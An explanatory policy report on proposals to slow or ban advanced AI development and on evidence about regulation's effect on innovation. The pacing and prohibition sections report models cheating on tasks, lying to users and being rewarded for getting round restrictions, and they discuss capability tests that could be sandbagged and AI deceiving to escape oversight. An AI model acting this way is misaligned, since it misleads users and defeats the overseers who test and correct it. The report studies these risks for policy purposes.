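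Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to "specify" and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. If the companies choose the limits, the requirement may do little unless CAISI can reject lenient ones. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would directly limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

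Any pacing rule has to limit something that officials can measure. The main candidates have different weaknesses:

| What the rule limits | How officials could measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Count the chips and check the developer's calculations | Better algorithms get more from the same computing power |
| Capabilities | Test the finished model | The result comes only after training |
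| Automation of research | Inspect records of who designed and approved each experiment | Human approval can become a formality |

Computing power is the easiest thing to check in advance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of three. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a rule that froze the physical computing power in each developer's largest training run would still let effective compute triple every year. A tenfold increase would take about 25 months instead of 12. But if AI systems sped up research enough for algorithms to improve tenfold a year, effective compute would grow at roughly its old pace despite the freeze. A limit on computing power may therefore need to be paired with a limit on automated research.

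Limits based on tested capabilities would track the danger more closely. A law could allow the longest time horizon on METR's tests to double once a year instead of every four months. If a developer trained a model with twice the permitted horizon, it would have to lock the model away for a year. The developer would then want a low score, so it might not give the model the tools it needs to perform at its best. Evaluators already struggle to prove that a model can't do something, and they would be relying on a company that gained from hiding what its model could do.

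Limits on automated research are the hardest to define. If a rule required a person to approve each experiment, a scientist could comply by approving 200 an hour, but wouldn't understand most of them. A better rule might require somebody to explain in writing why each major training run was safe, and let an inspector question that person. This would slow research to a speed people could follow, which is much of what supporters of pacing want.

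Rivals have to slow down too, because in Gan's model a company that slows down alone reduces the danger less than a common rule does. A national regulator can impose the same limit on every domestic company, but limiting foreign companies would require a treaty or similar laws in their countries.

The least demanding proposal is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their successors without human help. Whitesides's office says the bill responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*. It would not slow anyone down, but officials can't enforce a limit on automated research until they know how much of it is happening.

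### The argument for prohibition

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions make the ban temporary in principle, though it could last for decades. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agreed, or whether a vote or an opinion poll would establish public support.

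The most detailed plan for such a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Its researchers set out their reasons in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*:

1. Automated training produces a model's behaviour by adjusting up to trillions of weights, so nobody can write in a goal or reliably read one off.
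2. Developers have failed to stop existing models from cheating on tasks and lying to users.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower people, who would then have no chance to correct the mistake.
4. Even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators in the nuclear industry guard strictly against far less likely and less deadly accidents.

The first two claims are well supported, and OpenAI added to the evidence when it found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions. The third is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most put the chance lower. The fourth claim could still hold, because few people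 would accept even a 3% chance of extinction.

A stronger reply to MIRI is that waiting helps only if researchers learn something in the meantime. Many want to study advanced models directly, and a halt would limit them to existing models. Scher and colleagues think some delay is better than none because they consider developers nowhere near solving the problem. A halt could greatly reduce the danger if lessons from older models carry over to superintelligence, but otherwise it might mostly postpone it.

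### Two ways to write a ban

The Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would ban superintelligence nationwide with no expiry date. Congress would have to repeal or amend the law even if scientists later agreed on a safe method. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. For other advanced AI, companies would have to submit plans to a new federal department before development and get its approval before deployment. A scientific board would advise the department. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

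MIRI proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Its limits refer to computing power and hardware, so officials wouldn't have to decide whether a particular model was superintelligent. MIRI's *Summary* gives the main ones:

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
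| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster with the power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the treaty | Monitored or prohibited |

Larkfield's model, at 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be about 240 times over the upper limit. The limit on research matters because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed. If that computation kept falling threefold each year, in five years a developer could match Larkfield's model with a training run just within the limit. The limit on chips supports the limit on training by making a small hidden cluster of little use for evading it. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

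For a training run above the lower limit, the developer would hand over its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and a joint technical body could pause it if the results looked alarming. The head of the technical body could change the main thresholds in an emergency for up to 30 days. Governments could still allow the use of existing models, and the technical body could authorise some specialised training, such as for medicine.

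MIRI suggests that governments work towards this agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would agree to binding limits and bring in other countries only after testing ways to check compliance.

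### If foreign rivals carry on

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not do the same. House Speaker Mike Johnson says companies may slow down if they wish, but that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Supporters of a treaty accept much of this. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. This is a serious weakness in the Sanders-Casar bill, which would have officials seek international agreements but would not make the domestic pause conditional on them. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology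 industry, oppose a pause on those terms.

The objection is weaker against blocking a single model. If time horizons doubled every four months in both countries, a rival six months behind the US would have models with about a third of the American horizon. If the US took two months to fix a dangerous model, the rival's horizon would rise to about half of the American one, and the US would still be ahead. A country can use part of its lead to make its models safer, but it can't do so indefinitely.

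The race argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If neither country could control a superintelligence, building one first would bring no advantage, and both governments would have a selfish reason to stop. The first country to build one might gain a lasting military and economic advantage if it could control the system. Disagreements about a treaty with China therefore often stem from disagreements about how hard superintelligence would be to control.

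Even governments that wanted to stop would need to know that others had stopped too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret weapons programme. MIRI's proposal relies on tracking AI chips, which are easier to track than software. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The proposal would also let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice, and each country's intelligence agencies would carry out their own checks.

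A country would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the treaty, and during that time the other members could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A longer notice period would help only if a government that wanted to leave still let inspectors in.

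Tracking chips gets harder as more countries learn to make advanced ones and better algorithms reduce how many a cheater would need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that governments don't yet have the political will for their plan. There was little sign of it in September 2026, when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That week, Trump repeated his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

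### If the ban catches ordinary AI

The precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill are the clearest example of the problem. Poker programs have bluffed human players for years, so they have a capacity to deceive. A coding agent that rewrites its own instructions after a mistake arguably modifies its own functions. A model that explains university chemistry could give a weapon designer some help. If courts took each trait literally, the ban would cover many products that nobody considers close to superintelligence.

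Supporters can answer that legislators often write broad terms and leave a regulator to narrow them. The regulator might limit "deception" to deception that helps a model escape oversight, and "self-modification" to changes that make it substantially more capable. But people could go to prison for breaking this ban, so Congress would need to put those limits in the law itself.

The thresholds in MIRI's treaty avoid this vagueness, since a developer's lawyers can work out whether a training run is legal. But they would stop much ordinary development as well as superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took about four or five times the permitted amount of computation to train. People could go on using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation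 would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

A ban on fully automated AI research might be easier to keep narrow. It would apply to perhaps a dozen companies and would not affect chatbots, medical programs or most coding tools. Regulators would still have to distinguish an AI that helps researchers from one that replaces them, but they could inspect a company's records to see whether people or the AI made the decisions.

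### If the state gains too much power

A government that can block AI models can use that power to reward its friends and punish its critics. In the early 1970s, while The Washington Post was investigating Watergate, associates of President Nixon challenged the licences of two Florida television stations owned by the newspaper's parent company. The stations kept their licences, but the company had to pay to defend them and its share price fell. An administration with power over AI licences could put similar pressure on a developer whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers about the president.

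MIRI's treaty would need much wider powers. Officials would monitor every sizeable cluster of AI chips, and researchers could be forbidden to publish or even pursue some ideas. The technical body would keep the details of its tests on new models secret by default. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous agreement. As a last resort, members could launch targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, including those of countries that had never signed. A mistaken strike could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

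Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but argue that the present race creates more. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else without a licensing law. They also point out that a state afraid of a rival's superintelligence might attack even without a treaty, so it is better to have inspections and agreed procedures first. This reply persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely soon, because anyone who doubts that would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

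Ordinary legal limits address much of the objection to a national power to block models. Congress could restrict the grounds for blocking a model to specified physical dangers, set a deadline for each decision, provide for quick court review, and make the power expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it. Officials already pressure developers without any of these limits, so a carefully written law could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

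Those limits leave open who may use a blocked model. If officials kept a model off the market because it was too good at hacking, its developer and the security services might still use it. The public would be safer from criminals with the same tool, but two already powerful institutions would have an ability nobody else had. A law that blocks releases therefore also needs rules for internal and government use, and somebody outside both institutions to check compliance.

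## How might rules slow AI research?

A ban is meant to slow AI, but most rules have other aims, such as safer products or honest reporting. These rules may still slow research by using up money and staff, making developers wait for approval, leaving researchers unsure what the law allows, placing conflicting demands on companies, or pushing the work into another country. Each of these effects depends on different facts, so a particular rule may have one without the others.

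Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute analyst who objects to the White House's secret reviews, has long argued against over-regulation. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he contrasts Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one. In his view, European law treats inventors as "guilty until proven innocent" of harms that nobody has yet suffered. He credits America's lead in computing to decisions Congress made in the 1990s to let digital technology be "born free" rather than have an agency license it. He wants the same for AI, with states punishing harmful uses under their existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws but not regulating how companies develop models.

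Thierer accepts some new federal rules, and suggests that Congress consider transparency requirements or narrow liability rules, weigh them strictly against their costs, and have CAISI oversee the safety of frontier models. His comparison with the 1990s is weakest for the largest risks. Punishing harm afterwards worked tolerably well for websites because few of them could do irreversible damage. But an AI company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, or pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

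### Compliance costs and company size

Thierer worries most about small companies. He quotes a line from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, that "paperwork favors the powerful". Many compliance costs are fixed, since a company needs much the same legal advice and risk assessment whether it has a hundred customers or a million. Suppose a rule costs every AI company €300,000 a year, and each would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit:

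| Annual revenue | Compliance as a share of revenue | Profit without the rule | Profit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million | 10% | €300,000 | Nothing |
| €30 million | 1% | €3 million | €2.7 million |
| €3 billion | 0.01% | €300 million | €299.7 million |

The largest company may even profit from the rule. If the rule drove 100 of the smallest firms out of business and the largest gained a tenth of their combined €300 million in sales, it would earn another €3 million in profit, ten times what it spent on compliance.

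Large developers have sometimes asked for strict rules. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS. A company may support licensing because it fears the technology, because it can afford a licence more easily than its rivals, or both. But a lenient law can also suit a large developer. After Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026, Hashim complained that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and seemed to put the company's business interests ahead of safety.

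If the rule applied only to companies with more than €500 million in revenue, the two smaller companies in the table would pay nothing, and a company just above that threshold would pay 0.06% of its revenue. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies above a similar revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act also varies its duties with a developer's size. One of its Republican sponsors, Scott Franklin, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

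A compute threshold spares most small companies too, because they can't afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But a start-up that had raised billions and sold nothing could afford one, so a compute threshold would cover it while a revenue threshold would not. Either kind of threshold can discourage growth if crossing it is expensive. For example, if the duties cost €20 million a year and applied from €500 million in revenue, a company with €499 million that grew slightly would have to spend about 4% of its revenue on them.

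Compliance costs would slow frontier research only if they were large relative to a developer's budget and the money came out of research rather than profit. For a company that spends $1 billion on a model, €300,000 would be less than 0.1% of that spending. Compliance costs are a stronger objection to rules without a size threshold. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses will apply even to a five-person company that sells software for screening job applicants, although the Act lets small firms file simpler documentation.

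### Waiting for approval

The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, opposes a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would have the Energy Department develop licensing requirements for AI. It argues that established developers might cope with licensing, but their products would fall behind those from countries that don't require it, and start-ups would do even worse. A start-up with enough cash for six months, for example, would run out of money before a nine-month review ended.

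Delay matters more in AI than in most industries. If the time horizons that METR measures double every four months, they grow by about 68% in three months. If a model matched its best rivals but had to wait three months for approval while they didn't, it would have only about 60% of their time horizon by the time it went on sale. If all domestic developers faced the same wait, they would lose ground only to competitors abroad.

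Whether waiting for approval slows research depends on what needs approval. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would wait before releasing a model, but its researchers could keep working on the next one. The company would lose revenue and customer feedback during the wait, which might slow research indirectly. MIRI's proposed treaty would delay research directly, because officials would have to approve many training runs in advance.

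Officials can review quickly if they have a deadline and enough staff. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the example of American drug approvals. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to fund reviews. After that and later reforms, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Ten months would still be far too slow for AI, because the length of tasks AI can complete could grow more than fivefold in that time. Chinese regulators have been faster. Abiri, a law professor in China, reports that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot, an early rival to ChatGPT, by roughly six months, but most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the documentation was standardized.

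American developers may have to wait even without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the White House's reviews of new models as voluntary "in name only". On 12 June 2026 the administration made what LawAI calls an "unprecedented decision" to use export controls because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Developers can't plan around such a sudden decision the way they could around a deadline in a statute.

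### When publishing a model ends the exemption

Unclear rules can stop work that legislators never meant to touch. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that this could happen to academic AI research. They think that publishing a model can end the protection of the Act's research exemptions:

1. The Act exempts models and systems that somebody develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate exemption covers research on a product before it goes on the market.
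2. Computer scientists often publish their model and code with a paper, so that others can check and extend the work. Major conferences encourage them to.
3. Under the Act, a model goes on the market when somebody first supplies it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Uploading it to a site such as Hugging Face may count.
4. Neither exemption covers putting a model on the market, so researchers who publish may take on the duties of a commercial provider.

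Suppose a university team builds a system that ranks job applicants and posts it online with a demonstration website. Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so from December 2027 the team might have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, keep detailed records and protect it against attack. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or more. An open-source licence wouldn't exempt the team, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems.

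Publishing data alone carries less risk, since the Act regulates models and systems rather than datasets. But it bans some systems that build facial-recognition databases, and Wernick and Meding say that research such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of photographs for testing face recognition, could come near the bans.

The argument depends heavily on what "commercial" means. A university that gives a model away is not obviously doing business, and EU guidance on product law doesn't count occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act is also meant to bind public bodies, so a narrow reading of "commercial" would defeat its purpose. That reply isn't conclusive, because a public body that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, which brings it under the Act whether or not the activity is commercial.

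Wernick and Meding admit that regulators are unlikely to target universities, but they fear that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing. They judge the chance that the Act will influence research to be above 50%, based on an analogy with the EU's data-protection law rather than on measurement. If they are right about the exemptions, OpenAI may be able to rely on an exemption when it privately tests its most capable models, while a university could lose its protection by openly sharing a much weaker model. In late 2025 the Commission acknowledged that researchers need guidelines on the exemptions.

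### Fifty states or one Congress

Developers in the United States complain most about having to obey too many legislatures. Thierer and the law professor Kevin Frazier write in R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* that legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI-related laws in 2025 and passed more than 180. They cite a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, partly because farmers could raise some pigs for California and the rest as before. They say AI is different because even the richest developers can't afford to train a model to two standards, so the strictest state could end up setting the rules for everyone.

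This argument applies only to laws that require changes to the model itself. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require documents and reports, and a developer can send two states different reports about the same model. It can also use filters or added instructions to adjust the model's answers for users in one place, without retraining it. Two states' laws would conflict if one required something that the other prohibited and the developer couldn't separate their users.

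Even rules that don't contradict each other can add up, a concern Marar (2026) raises in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*. If 50 states each required an annual report that took $20,000 of lawyers' time, a company would spend $1 million a year on reports with much the same content. Some Democrats share this concern. Representative Sam Liccardo, in *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee*, describes "a minefield of potentially conflicting AI safety laws from 50 states". Thierer quotes New York's Governor Hochul as saying, three months before she signed the RAISE Act, that differing state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation".

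Congress could end the patchwork through preemption, the displacement of state laws by a national one. The House voted in May 2025 to suspend most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then turned to an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on 11 December 2025. It objects to "50 different regulatory regimes" and gives federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

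- The Justice Department sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies consider withholding grants from states unless they agree not to enforce such laws.
- The federal communications and trade commissions examine whether federal rules can override state ones.

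The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI rules. The bill could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

A president can direct federal officials but can't repeal a state's law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, has made this point throughout the dispute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Legal pressure may still have led Colorado to weaken its AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department went to court over the act, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices to consumers. EPIC says the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". But legislators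 might have weakened the original anyway, since they had already delayed it and the governor had criticised its complexity.

Opponents of preemption also question the industry's motives. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that companies and investors promote the patchwork argument because it helps them fight off regulation and win subsidies. That may be true, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A better objection is that Congress has no general law on frontier models, and preemption without one would remove the states' safety rules without replacing them.

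Proposals in Congress have since moved closer to the states' position. The draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June 2026 included a three-year preemption of state laws, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Suspend most state AI regulation for ten years |
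| Trahan-Obernolte draft, June 2026 | Preempt state laws for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Override weaker state laws and keep stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Leave stronger state laws in place |

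Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption from the latest bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The House is less likely to return to broad preemption once Democrats take control in January 2027.

Trahan's approach, known as floor preemption, would give everyone a minimum of protection, but developers would still face different rules in different states because each state could go further. It could also be hard to tell whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. Suppose federal law required a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, and a state required one within 24 hours, but only if somebody died. The state's deadline would be stricter but its coverage would be narrower, so a court might have to decide which rule applied.

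### Moving abroad and losing the race

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Smaller companies may find it easier to move. Abiri cites a survey by the British industry group Tech Nation in which 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the UK. Founders who consider moving don't always do so, and they have reasons other than regulation.

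Moving lets a company escape a rule only if the rule depends on where the company works. The EU's AI Act depends mainly on where a company sells, so a developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to obey it to serve European customers. Critics of regulation partly concede this when they complain about its reach. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, prepared for a House hearing, Thierer warns that a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect" are squeezing American innovators wherever they are. But limits on training or on clusters of chips apply where the hardware is, so they could well drive research abroad unless other countries adopted them too.

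Abiri adds that China, the rival that American politicians mention most, has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Abiri also draws on work by the legal scholar Anu Bradford to argue that Europe's technology companies lag mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, rather than technology regulation.

These replies are part of a broader argument against what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. That belief makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if arriving first makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.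 If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safeguards gains a brief advantage and then faces competitors with equally dangerous systems. Abiri also thinks clear rules can speed up development, because companies and investors know what to expect.

The first of these arguments is a strong one against permanently giving up safety rules, but it depends on a lead of a few months being worth little. If AI systems did most AI research, a lead that short might decide who reached superintelligence first. And even if good rules can speed up development, legislators may not write good ones. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest.

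Abiri's example of California's zero-emission rules helping to create Tesla also applies poorly to AI. Those rules pushed other carmakers to buy credits from companies like Tesla, but laws such as SB 53 give AI developers no comparable source of income.

### Can rules hold back safety research?

Rules meant to make AI safer can also hinder research into its dangers. The AI Act bans using certain systems as well as selling them, so a team that ran somebody else's manipulative AI in its laboratory to learn how to detect such systems might break the law. Wernick and Meding think the Act leaves "a very narrow leeway" for this work because the research exemption covers only systems developed specifically for science.

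Safety researchers outside the large companies depend on published model weights, because developers seldom let outsiders examine the inner workings of closed models. If legal uncertainty led universities and small developers to publish fewer models, these researchers would have fewer new ones to study, although they could still study older ones.

Security rules could also slow research on the most capable models. The White House's framework reportedly requires a high-security environment for models under review. This makes theft harder, but it could also keep out independent researchers who might notice a danger the official tests miss. Export controls could narrow access further. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, and many AI researchers there are foreign citizens.

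Developers already restrict outside access voluntarily to protect their secrets and reputations. Regulation can therefore increase access as well as restrict it. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. Legislators could also give approved safety researchers the kind of access that the FRONTIER Act's July text would give auditors, without requiring developers to publish their weights.

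## What do studies show about regulation and innovation?

Compliance costs, delays and unclear rules could all slow AI research, but how much is an open question. Economists have measured how labour law and privacy law affect innovation and, much more tentatively, how AI law does. They can't observe innovation directly, so they count patents, new products or investment deals and estimate how many there would have been without the rule. Most disagreements about the results are about that estimate.

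### French companies that stop at 49 employees

French companies with 50 or more employees have several duties that smaller companies don't, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll and creating a health and safety committee. If these duties discourage innovation, the effect should be strongest among companies just below the threshold, because an invention that helped them grow would also push them over it.

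Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's 2023 paper *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* used tax records for 182,347 French companies between 1994 and 2007, matched to their patents. The companies had between 10 and 100 employees when they first appeared in the data. Larger companies were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent dropped sharply among companies with just under 50 employees.

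Companies of that size might be unusual in other ways, so the economists ran a second test on 20,640 exporting manufacturers. When foreign demand for a company's products rose for reasons it didn't control, the company normally filed more patents about two years later. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded far less, which suggests they may have been avoiding growth.

Aghion and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these patterns to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from larger companies innovating less. The 5.7% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the dip below 50 employees is visible in the raw data.

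The dip almost disappears for the best patents, the 10% that later inventors cited most. A company that expects to cross the threshold has reason to do so with an invention large enough to justify the extra duties. Accounting for this in the model reduces the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3%, because small improvements are valuable too. The rules also had little effect on patents for automation, which lets a company produce more without hiring.

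The study measures the losses caused by the French rules but not their benefits. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that workers may gain security and a say in management, and that this could build trust. Labour rules also have a different purpose from safety rules. Works councils, for example, aren't meant to make a company's products less dangerous, so we can't tell from the study whether a safety rule that reduced innovation by 5.7% would be worth having.

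### The apps that disappeared

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the well-studied law most similar to the AI Act. It covers digital products, applies to foreign companies with European users, and carries fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The paper attributes both changes to the law.

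Researchers usually check such a claim with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one. If app launches fell by 40% in a region with a new privacy law and by 10% in a region without one, the estimated effect of the law would be the 30-point difference. This assumes that launches in the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

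Janßen and colleagues couldn't find an unregulated group for comparison, because the GDPR protects Europeans wherever an app's developer lives. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The law may have driven out apps worldwide, or something else may have caused them to disappear.

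In *Response*, a critique from the University of Oxford, Kollnig and Binns (2022) suggest that Google's removal of outdated apps, rather than the GDPR, may explain the fall in the number of apps in its store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it carried out its first large removal of outdated ones. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps from its store, and there was no comparable drop there.

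This is a serious objection to the finding about vanished apps, but it doesn't invalidate the study. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that asked for none. When the economists surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

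The evidence on new apps is stronger. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain, although a maturing market might have slowed launches in both stores. The drop in launches also matters more to users than the loss of existing apps, which had only about 3.3% of the market. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters half of all launches also prevents many successful apps.

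Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR will eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third. They assume that the law caused the whole fall in launches, and they leave out the value of privacy itself. Privacy improved somewhat, as the share of new apps that requested sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, but that share was already declining.

### American investors in European start-ups

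Investment data offer a better comparison because start-ups in the United States were less exposed to the GDPR than those in Europe. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, found that European technology start-ups attracted fewer deals and less money after May 2018 than start-ups elsewhere. New companies, companies that relied on data and those that sold to consumers lost the most.

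In a follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-differences on deals from 2014 to 2019 to examine which investors had pulled back. Compared with deals in American start-ups, the number of European deals led by US investors fell by 20.6% and the amount invested by 13.2%. Deals completed by EU investors also fell, by 13.0% in number and 4.5% in value, but those changes were small enough to be chance. NBER's summary of the research, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), gives the sample as 97,717 deals and the estimated loss to Europe as about $1.6 billion a year. The effect weakened over time. American investors also joined more deals led by European investors, so some of them had changed how they invested in Europe instead of leaving.

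The comparison is weaker because the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in January 2018. If the cut made American start-ups more attractive, Europe would seem to have lost ground even if the GDPR had no effect.

A revised version of the paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) deals with much of this problem by adding a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't. A tax cut that helped every American industry equally would cancel out in this comparison. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the others. This result is more convincing than the original but narrower. It doesn't show how much money European start-ups lost in total, because a round drops out of the count if the American investor took on a European partner.

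The Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group, supported two of the economists who wrote the first version, so the stricter test is welcome. The effect was still substantial in that test.

### Early evidence on AI rules

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, reach a much more favourable verdict on European rules. They start from the gap in research intensity, which is spending on research and development as a share of GDP. From 2021 to 2023 it averaged 2.22% in the EU and 3.55% in the United States. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they estimate how much of the gap each of six factors explains:

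| Factor | Share of the EU-US gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Less public spending on research | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| A less integrated market | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% |

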